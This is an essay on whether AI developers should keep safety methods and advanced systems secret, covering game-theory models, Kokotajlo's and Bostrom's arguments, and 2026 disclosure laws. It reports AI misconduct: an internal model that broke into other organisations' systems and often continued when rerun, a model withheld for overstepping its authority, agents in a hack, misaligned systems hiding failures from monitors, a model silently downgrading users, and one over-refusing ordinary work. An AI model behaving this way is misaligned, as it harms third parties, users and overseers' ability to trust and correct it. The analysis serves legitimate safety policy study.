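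The secret work on DES therefore protected its users for about 13 years from an attack that most of them had never heard of. Anyone could also study the cipher and try to break it, so users did not have to take its security entirely on trust. Diffie and Hellman publicly warned in the 1970s that its keys were too short. The Electronic Frontier Foundation showed they were right in 1998, when it built a machine that found a key in less than three days by trying one after another.

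An AI company could sell a well-aligned model without explaining how it had aligned it, just as banks could use DES without knowing why IBM had chosen the tables. The company's customers would benefit, but its rivals couldn't use the method to train their own models.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States had reason to want its main enemy's weapons to be safer. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including weapons for allied forces.

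RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the United States as having cooperated with the Soviet Union on the locks to make itself safer. It is harder to establish exactly what the Americans told the Soviets, and when. The case is therefore better evidence that rivals can have a reason to share safety technology than of how they would share it.

The United States was slow to use the locks itself. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that various short-range nuclear weapons still lacked them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the code for launching American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The air force replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, but this does not directly contradict his claim. A developer with a safety solution could be just as slow to apply it, particularly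 if it made the work less convenient.

An engineer can explain how a bomb's lock works without explaining how to build a better bomb, and can test the lock by entering the wrong code. An alignment method would probably be part of how a developer trains its models, so it would be harder to share on its own. RAND warns that American help with Chinese AI safety could also improve Chinese AI capabilities, and suggests that cooperation on reporting incidents and managing risk may be safer than technical help.

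### Why a developer might share or withhold a method

A developer has a selfish reason to share a safety solution if a rival's accident could harm the developer too. Armstrong's measure of enmity can show when this reason is strong enough to justify sharing. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of winning a race and a method that makes its AI 90% likely to be safe. Its only rival has a 40% chance of winning, and the rival's AI is 50% likely to be safe without the method and 90% likely with it.

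If the developer's enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe success is worth half as much to it as its own. Keeping the method secret is then worth 0.64, and sharing it 0.72. The method might also make the rival's AI more capable, but sharing would still be worthwhile unless it raised the rival's chance of winning by more than about 18 percentage points. If the enmity is 0.9, an increase of about 2 points is enough to make the developer keep the method secret.

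These numbers are invented, but sharing a safety method can boost a rival's capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make the systems safer. The method later helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A description of a safety method can also reveal how a company chooses its training data, or what its unreleased models can do.

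A company might also keep a safety method secret because safer models could attract customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers may not be able to tell how safe a complex AI system is, and so may not pay more for a safer one. This weakens the commercial reason to keep a safety method secret, but also the commercial reason to develop one. Much of the benefit of safety goes to people who are not customers, so a company that cares only about profit will tend to invest too little in safety.

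Askell and colleagues think companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another and would share large gains from cooperating. It also helps if they would all suffer badly from a failure to cooperate, and if none would gain or lose much when one failed to return a favour. A severe AI disaster would be a shared loss of this kind, but rivals that hide their work have little reason to trust one another. Developers could partly solve this by sharing methods that mainly prevent accidents and keeping secret those that clearly improve performance, though they can't always tell which is which.

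### What developers share now

AI companies already publish a lot of safety research. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents were more effective but less aligned than single agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project in which Claude looked for ways to use a weaker model to train a stronger one. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic released the full transcript of what Mythos 5 had done, and it plans to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results.

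Outsiders can't tell how much safety research the companies keep to themselves. Anthropic released the embarrassing transcript, but it also removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's report on Anthropic's pace of development. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on "strategic" papers could delay a safety method if the company thought it commercially valuable. A company may more readily publish a failure that is already known, or a method for correcting small models, than a technique that gives its best product an advantage.

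OpenAI's 2018 charter made an unusually direct promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter also said that OpenAI expected sharing safety research to become more important even as it published less of its other work. But the promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified, and the two would have to agree on the details when both had a great deal to lose. The promise also applied only when a rival was ahead, so it did not commit OpenAI to giving its safety methods to those behind it if OpenAI was in the lead.

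### Why a shared method may not lower the risk

Better safety methods may lead AI developers to build more capable systems, just as better brakes may lead drivers to go faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Robert Trager and colleagues built a model of it in 2022, which the research group Modeling Cooperation later turned into an interactive web tool. In the model, a company can accept more risk in return for a more capable AI system. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability safer, but it also lets companies build more capable systems at the same risk. Competition gives them a reason to do so, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

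A simpler model than Trager's shows how that can happen. Two identical companies choose how capable to make their systems, x and y. The first company wins with probability x/(x + y), and if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability kx, where k is the risk per unit of capability. If it cares only about winning safely, it chooses x to maximise x/(x + y) × (1 − kx). When both companies do this, each chooses a capability of 1/(3k), so the risk of disaster is one in three whatever the value of k.

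A better safety method lowers k, but the companies respond by increasing x until they reach the limit on what they can build, which is 10 units in the table.

| Risk per unit of capability, k | Capability the companies choose | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 33% |
| 3.3% | 10 (the limit) | 33% |
| 2% | 10 (the limit) | 20% |
| 1% | 10 (the limit) | 10% |

In the table, halving the danger from 10% to 5% does not reduce the total risk, while halving it from 2% to 1% cuts the total risk in half. Modeling Cooperation draws the same conclusion from Trager's model. Small improvements may not help if companies are already holding back for safety, but any improvement helps if they are already building the most capable systems they can. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough can increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely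 in practice.

Companies in 2026 seem to fall between these cases. A shortage of chips limits how quickly they can build more capable systems, so they can't turn all the benefit of a safety method into faster development. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority. If somebody gave OpenAI a method that fixed this, the company would probably release the model or give it more freedom internally. Greater use of a more capable system would then offset part of the safety gain.

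Risk compensation is not a good reason to keep a safety solution secret. Even if companies offset the entire safety gain by building more capable systems, people would get more useful AI for the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, faster safety work also makes it easier for rivals to hold back. But if a group published a method and left the rest to the companies, risk might fall less than the group hoped. A limit on capability or a required level of safety would preserve more of the safety gain.

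### Trading technology for restraint

A leading developer could make sharing conditional on a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

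Paying the laggard to stop would be simpler but less reliable. The leader would no longer need to pay once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule.

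The size of the leader's advantage affects whether a bargain is possible. When early AI advances are not very valuable, the leader can persuade a rival to stay out if the rival is far enough behind. When both the early advances and the final prize are very valuable, a bargain requires the rival to be close enough to force the leader to deal. Under some conditions, a bargain works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large.

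Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. They are optimistic partly because a leader can hide its discoveries only by not turning them into products, which costs it money. This is less reassuring now that AI companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research, because a company can benefit from a hidden discovery without selling anything.

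The nuclear treaty is somewhat encouraging. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them, though they acknowledge that many other countries relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Critics argue that civilian assistance has also spread knowledge useful for making weapons. RAND has a similar concern about sharing AI safety methods.

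Withholding a safety solution would work poorly in such a bargain. If a rival refused to slow down, the leader would have to either share the method anyway or let the rival race without one. A rival's accident could harm the leader too, so the threat to withhold the method would not be very believable. The leader would do better to share the method freely and bargain with other technology, such as medical or industrial uses of AI.

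### Whether somebody has already solved alignment

If a frontier developer had secretly solved alignment, its own systems, including unreleased ones, should have stopped behaving badly. The developer could also prove much of its claim without revealing the method, by letting outsiders test a model it had aligned. It would have commercial reasons to do this, since many businesses would pay for an AI agent that never exceeded its authority.

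Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies are not secretly holding a solution. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 broke into other organisations' systems. It stopped once it identified them as real, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the exercise from various points. So Anthropic had not reserved a solution for its private systems, and the company describes alignment as "unsettled science". OpenAI also held back a valuable model because it couldn't rely on the model's behaviour. A company could in theory stage such failures to hide a success, but it would damage its reputation and invite investigations to conceal something it could sell.

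Outsiders have less evidence about groups without public models. Safe Superintelligence has no product that could misbehave in front of customers, so they can infer little from its silence. MIRI, which kept most of its alignment research private for years, says its main attempt largely failed. A small group might have a good theory unknown to anyone else, but without access to a frontier system it could not know whether the theory worked on one. A government with a secret solution would also need a highly capable system to test it on. It might get access to one from a company, but some of the company's staff would then probably know about the work.

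It is therefore very unlikely that anyone has a safety solution they have good reason to trust. Much more likely, several companies have unpublished techniques that make their models somewhat better behaved. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods in one study, and a company could run many such searches without announcing the results.

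## The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo no longer thinks openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He had expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads.

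His argument has four steps:

1. A company builds AGI, and its leaders keep it secret for months while using it to build even more capable systems. They fear a public backlash and rivals who might race harder, and they don't want anyone to shut them down.
2. Only a few dozen people can then check whether the system is aligned. An equally small group of company leaders and White House officials decides which of their warnings to take seriously.
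3. A hurried and largely automated project will probably produce at least a few alignment failures that the system tries to hide. Once the system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic.
4. If the system is aligned after all, the same small group controls it. They could use it to take over the government, and even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it in smaller ways.

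Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its makers believe is aligned. His rough odds for different kinds of failure add little to the argument, because they sum to only 95% and the largest share goes to a category he doesn't define in his list.

Step 4 applies if step 3 is wrong, so someone who expects alignment to go well still has to answer his argument about power. But steps 3 and 4 both depend on steps 1 and 2. If leaders could not hide AGI, or did not want to, most of the argument would fail.

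### Whether leaders would hide AGI

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic held a finished model for more than three months without releasing it, but it also publicised the abilities of Mythos Preview while keeping that model from most people. OpenAI published mathematics from a system that nobody outside the company could use. But neither company was announcing AGI, and an announcement would be much less attractive if it might lead a government to shut the project down.

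Kokotajlo acknowledges that hiding AGI could be impractical if it had to learn from millions of customers. The need for revenue could be another obstacle. A reader of *Model access for third-parties*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, had asked how companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The post put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale at about 10%, but described it as more likely than not that companies would keep superhuman AI researchers to themselves until they had built superintelligence.

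The second step doesn't require complete secrecy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought that people in the industry and their investors would basically know what was happening, while everyone else could dismiss the rumours as hype because no credible source had confirmed them. Independent researchers still couldn't test the system.

### Whether more reviewers would catch the errors

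Kokotajlo expects disclosure to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and criticising the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He doesn't show how he arrived at the range, but it is plausible if brainpower means the number of people. He wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. If 30 insiders would otherwise do the checking, that is more than 300 times as many people, although most of the outsiders would know the system less well and spend less time on it.

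The benefit of adding reviewers depends on whether they would all make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer independently had a 0.2% chance of finding a flaw. Thirty reviewers would have a 6% chance of finding it, 300 would have a 45% chance, and 3,000 would almost certainly find it. But if there were a 50% chance that no existing test could reveal the flaw, the chance of finding it could not exceed 50%, however many people looked. A system that deliberately hides its misalignment is the kind of problem that existing tests are most likely to miss.

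Kokotajlo's own comparison with rockets supports this worry. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood physics and decades of measurements, and its new rockets still blow up. AI developers can't calculate what goals training will give a model, or reliably measure those goals afterwards. Outside reviewers would have the same difficulty, but they could still show that a company's evidence did not support its claim of safety, as METR did with Anthropic's February report. This would be a reason to slow down even if nobody had found a flaw.

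Outsiders might also use what they learned to make AI more capable, so it isn't obvious that disclosure would help safety in particular. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it might, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. They may also care more about safety relative to performance, since they gain less from the product's success.

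Bostrom added that an unusually altruistic team might do better without outsiders, who could dilute its focus on safety. He warned that most teams probably see themselves as unusually altruistic, so this exception would be easy to abuse.

Reviewers may add little if they can only read documents. According to *Model access for third-parties*, outside researchers will increasingly need the best models to do their work, and public models will probably lag three to six months behind. The post uses AI Futures Project projections in which the best internal model of February 2029 speeds up software research by a factor of 84, and a model six months older by a factor of only 3.3. These figures are very speculative, and according to the post they probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders mostly do other kinds of work.

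Restrictions can also make access less useful. In the comments under the same post, one reader reported that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for his team's safety research. A researcher at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI might affect society, said Claude Fable 5 had often refused to help with ordinary strategy work. Another commenter pointed out that studying a model requires a different kind of access from using one. Researchers may need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings, which ordinary customers usually can't do.

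Publicity could make companies less careful. One reader who replied to Kokotajlo estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce safety efforts overall, since companies might spend money on public relations and lawsuits instead of safety. Customers who heard about a better model might also press the company to release it. Others might demand a pause, and it is hard to predict which group would be louder.

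Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the final decisions. He hopes they would at least hear from a wider range of people first.

### Whether secrecy concentrates power

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret AGI project to tell the president about it even if they intend to abuse their power. If they didn't tell him, an employee could reveal the project and the White House might shut it down. If they had already asked for his help in keeping the technology from China, he would probably regard that employee as a traitor. He wouldn't have the expertise to judge the project's safety case, and he would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak. So a government could be involved in a secret project without being much of a check on it.

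One reader objected that disclosure would only change who had the power. In this view, whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system effectively controls the future. If the developers told the government, the president would choose the goals. If they tried to organise a public vote, the government might take over the process, or the vote might go badly, since nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people.

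This objection shows that disclosure would not be enough to spread power widely. But courts, legislatures and employees can't resist an abuse they have never heard of. The objection doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that the most extreme outcomes would become less likely if more of society knew what was happening.

Disclosure could also lead the state to take more control. In 2017 Bostrom predicted that openness about capabilities might make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to intervene. After Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House took the milder step of asking the company not to give more customers access, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

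The government went further in June. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Paul, Weiss, 2026). Anthropic found the order so complicated to follow that it withdrew both models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The immediate cause was therefore a weakness in a product on sale, so the case only partly supports Bostrom's prediction.

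The Stimson Center argues that restricting access to powerful models gives too much control to a few companies and agencies. It cites the example of Fable 5, which passed requests from users suspected of distillation (training another model on its answers) to an older model without telling them. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

Kokotajlo and the Stimson Center are concerned about different kinds of power. He mainly worries that outsiders won't know what a system can do, while the Stimson Center worries that few people will be able to use it. Telling the public about a model but letting almost nobody use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, addresses much of Kokotajlo's concern but not the Stimson Center's.

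### What secrecy can protect

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as the risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories of information hazard are especially relevant to AI.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In AI, an example would be the weights of a model that can break into computer systems. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous because a capable reader can work out the details. The idea that a bomb could use nuclear fission was an idea hazard in the 1930s, and knowing which kind of training had produced a big advance in AI could be one now. Even demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

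An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something that is already public. A criminal has many possible ways to cause harm and doesn't know which would work best. If a company announces that its model is especially good at attacking web browsers, he may have less searching to do.

These hazards justify some secrecy, but Bostrom did not claim that they usually outweigh the benefits of sharing information. He thought the best response was often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. He also warned that clumsy attempts to conceal information can backfire, because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable, as Flyorov did when he noticed the missing papers on nuclear fission.

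The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without supervision, and the company can't take it back. Kokotajlo agrees that terrorists should not have the weights. He thinks people exaggerate the other security risks of disclosure, and he expects project leaders and officials to exaggerate them most.

### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

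A developer with a large lead has time to make its system safer. Bostrom imagined a project that needed six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the AI was working. A leader nine months ahead could do this work and still finish first, but one three months ahead would lose its lead by doing it. A tight race also makes it harder to use a safety method that limits performance. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with close rivals might feel unable to use it.

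Publishing code and research would shrink the lead and let more groups get close to the frontier. Having more groups there would raise the chance that at least one was willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 27% with three rivals and 88% with 20.

This is a good argument against publishing the methods behind an advanced system, but a much weaker one for hiding the system itself. A leading developer could announce what its system can do and publish its safety case while keeping the training methods private, and its rivals would still have to discover those methods themselves.

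The leader might also use its lead for something other than safety. Kokotajlo expects it to spend the extra months making its AI more capable, and if the project is secret, nobody outside can check. A company that asked the public to accept secrecy for the sake of safety could let outsiders confirm that it had paused to work on safety. Without such evidence, a company could promise to do so without intending to keep its word.

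A very large lead may also be impossible to keep. In his 2011 paper, Bostrom suggested that military secrets might leak faster as the gap between two countries grows, so that neither could ever stay much more than one generation of weapons ahead. Developing new weapons faster would then only speed up both sides. He concluded that the leading country might do best to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead. If AI secrets leak in the same way, a safety-minded developer in the lead has a reason to limit its pace, whether or not its work is secret.

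### Whether an announcement would start a rush

Kokotajlo's old view depended on the idea that announcing a breakthrough would make rivals go faster. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can either way. This is probably too strong, because a company at full capacity can still go faster by skipping a safety test. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project by spying and hacking. Like the Manhattan Project, it would then be known to a foreign rival but not to most of Congress.

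The point about spying is more convincing for China than for American competitors. A reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on one another as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. He thought Kokotajlo's proposals could speed up other developers by showing them which research to pursue, helping them raise money, and letting them train their models on the leader's answers.

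Announcing a secret may change how a rival government reacts, even if the rival already knows it or would find out anyway. A spy's report goes to a few officials, who may doubt it or have trouble winning support for an expensive response. A public announcement gives them something to show a legislature, and it may create popular demand for a national effort.

In the same discussion, another reader said that the objection gave companies good reasons not to disclose on their own, but that a rule for the whole industry should be judged by its overall effect. Such a rule might bring the companies closer together in the race, and they might then spend less on safety, but it might also bring in outsiders who could slow the race down. The two readers agreed that more transparency would probably increase safety spending, though neither had data. Formal models of races yield no general answer either.

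Some of the danger may come from partial disclosure. Bostrom noted that when incomplete information causes harm, the best remedy is sometimes to provide more information. For example, a rival might panic if a company announced that its AI could do months of research without help. The rival would have less reason to hurry if the company also published results showing that the AI often exceeded its authority and needed constant supervision.

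### What to disclose, and to whom

Kokotajlo now thinks he was wrong to treat openness as a single choice between publishing everything and hiding everything. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna had already asked in *Clopen AI* (2016) which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The following table lists six things that a developer of a very capable system could disclose.

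| Item | What outsiders gain | What rivals or criminals gain | A reasonable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's existence | A reason to ask questions and request tests | Evidence that such a system is possible, and a target for theft | The public |
| Capability results | Time to prepare, and better forecasts | An idea of how far behind they are and what to work on | The public, without details that help attackers |
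| The safety case | A chance to find mistakes in the company's reasoning | Little help in building AI, but perhaps some in evading security | The public in edited form, and trusted reviewers in full |
| Safety methods | Safer systems from other developers | Sometimes a more capable product | All developers, unless the method mainly improves performance |
| Capability methods | Faster science and more competition | A shorter route to the same system | A few reviewers who agree to confidentiality |
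| The weights | Freedom to study and change the model without permission | A working copy that nobody can recall | Almost nobody, with monitored access for researchers |

The existence of an ordinary new model is hardly a secret, but the existence of the first AGI would settle whether AGI can be built with current methods. Disclosing it might encourage rivals and their investors. Yet the public would have a stronger claim to know this than any of the other items, which nobody can ask for without knowing that the AGI exists.

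Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview shows that a company can disclose a capability without disclosing everything that makes it dangerous. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, the model could turn a flaw it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic published details of only about 1% of the security flaws the model had found, because software makers had not yet repaired the rest. Readers could therefore judge how serious the risk was. Criminals could also learn that AI had become good at this kind of work, but not where the unrepaired flaws were.

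Publishing a safety case probably offers the best trade-off of the six. Kokotajlo thinks the arguments in it would do little to help a rival race faster. He may be underestimating one risk, because a full safety case could describe how the company guards its weights and monitors its models. Those details could help a thief steal the weights or a misaligned model evade its monitors. The company could remove them from the public version and show them to reviewers it trusted.

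Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much about other things. But some methods for making AI safer, such as the training on human judgements described earlier, also make it more useful.

Capability methods are the hardest item to judge, partly because publishing them affects the distribution of power as well as the race. Bostrom gave a simple model of this. Suppose building an advanced AI requires k separate ideas, and a researcher finds each at a rate of r a year. After y years, a lone researcher has found any given idea with probability p = 1 − exp(−ry), and all k with probability pᵏ. For a group of n researchers, the probability for each idea rises to q = 1 − exp(−rny), so the group is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely as the lone researcher to have all k.

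With r = 0.1, a group of 20 and a period of one year, the group is about 750 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three missing ideas. If other people have already published two of them, the group is only about 9 times as likely to find the third. Publication therefore helps small groups catch up with large ones, which spreads power but also gives more people the chance to build something dangerous. The effect would be weaker if a project also needed an enormous number of chips. Bostrom thought that openness would then favour whoever already had the most money and computing power.

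The case for secrecy also depends on timing. Methods that a company publishes many years before anyone can build AGI will probably have spread by then even without publication, so withholding them would achieve little. Near the end of a race, the same openness could deprive the leader of the time it needs for safety. Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, but noted that if a company can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of AGI.

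The main alternative to publishing weights is *structured access*, in which researchers use or study a model through a system the company controls. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* examined how much access outside researchers need and how to provide it without letting dangerous capabilities spread. One critic worried about misuse by Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers, but became more optimistic after considering that a company could limit each person's use and have people, helped by AI, check about one in a thousand conversations.

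Withholding weights may give defenders only a limited amount of time. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that models with public weights are six to nine months behind the frontier. If so, defenders have less than a year to repair their systems before criminals can download a similar model. The Stimson Center would therefore spend more on repairing software and less on restricting models. But even a few months help if defenders use them to make repairs, so the short delay is a reason to do both.

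### The disagreements that remain

Bostrom warned about openness in 2017 and Kokotajlo warned about secrecy in 2025, but they agree on most of the items in the table. Bostrom mainly objected to sharing code and scientific methods near the end of a race, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. Kokotajlo mainly asks for disclosure of capabilities and safety cases, which would let outsiders supervise a project without being able to copy it. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, so it disagrees with Anthropic mainly about how long such restrictions should last.

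There is more disagreement about capability results. Kokotajlo would have companies publish their best internal scores once their systems reached an agreed level. Bostrom thought this kind of openness would help society prepare but might intensify the race. A company could share its results only with the government, but that would do little to address Kokotajlo's fear that a few executives and officials will hold all the power. Bostrom noted a similar division between people who want experts to handle the subject quietly and people who think it too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

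People can also agree about the effects of openness and still want different things. Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up AI somewhat. Faster progress appeals to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since almost 1% of them die each year and advanced AI might save many of those who remain. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care much more about avoiding a disaster that prevented those generations from existing, and would accept a longer wait for advanced AI.

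The most practical disagreement is about who decides what is too dangerous to disclose. The people who know enough to judge are usually insiders, and they may benefit from keeping the secret. In his 2011 paper, Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that insiders got much of their power from access to secrets and would naturally see publication as a threat to national security. One of Kokotajlo's proposals would partly address this by having companies encourage their employees to comment publicly on the safety case, including critically, without asking permission first.

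## Laws and outside checks that reach unreleased systems

Laws in the European Union and three American states require AI developers to report certain facts about a system before it goes on sale, and sometimes even if it never does. Insiders therefore no longer have full control over what to disclose. But officials mostly receive documents that companies write about themselves, so they still depend on what each company looked for and how honestly it describes the results.

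### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the number estimated for GPT-4. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan such runs well in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

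A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Developers who sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must submit an initial report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and within two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers who don't sign, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

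Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company only uses internally, because the rules apply to models placed on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide courts but are not binding, exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A company that kept its best model in a California data centre could still argue that the Act does not cover that model.

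California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risks of using models internally. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

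Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the law's public transparency reports with the EU's approach, in which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. The internal-use summaries are closer to the EU's approach. The public can't request them, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, as Plural, a service that tracks legislation, explains.

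A state official may therefore know more about an internal model than a voter does, but only as much as the company has found out. A company that checked only superficially for problems would have little to summarise. Companies can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These grounds would cover most of the reasons companies already give for withholding information.

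New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure. Developers must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

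Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large developers to have a framework that covers internal use. The framework must describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. According to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, an overview by the software supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

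The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Still, if an auditor found that a company had skipped promised tests on an internal model, the audit would give outsiders information they currently have no reliable way to get.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must report, and to whom | Internal use | Penalty |
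|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models on the EU market trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model's existence and serious incidents, to the European Commission; signatories of the code also send risk reports | Unclear if the company never sells the model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of internal risk assessments, and critical incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
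| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the same models as in California | Critical incidents within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, at least for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Mainly large developers, on terms close to California's | Critical incidents within 72 hours, and audit results, to the state emergency agency and attorney general | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
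| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | No legal duty to report | OpenAI counts reviews of its unreleased models towards it | None |

The American fines are small for these companies. OpenAI reportedly had annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars in 2026, so $3 million would be less than an hour's revenue. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably worry its executives and investors more than the fine.

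### The White House accord and ordinary law

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company that broke its pledge would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps Trump's anger.

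Some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

A state can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI agents running on experimental models. The suit relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

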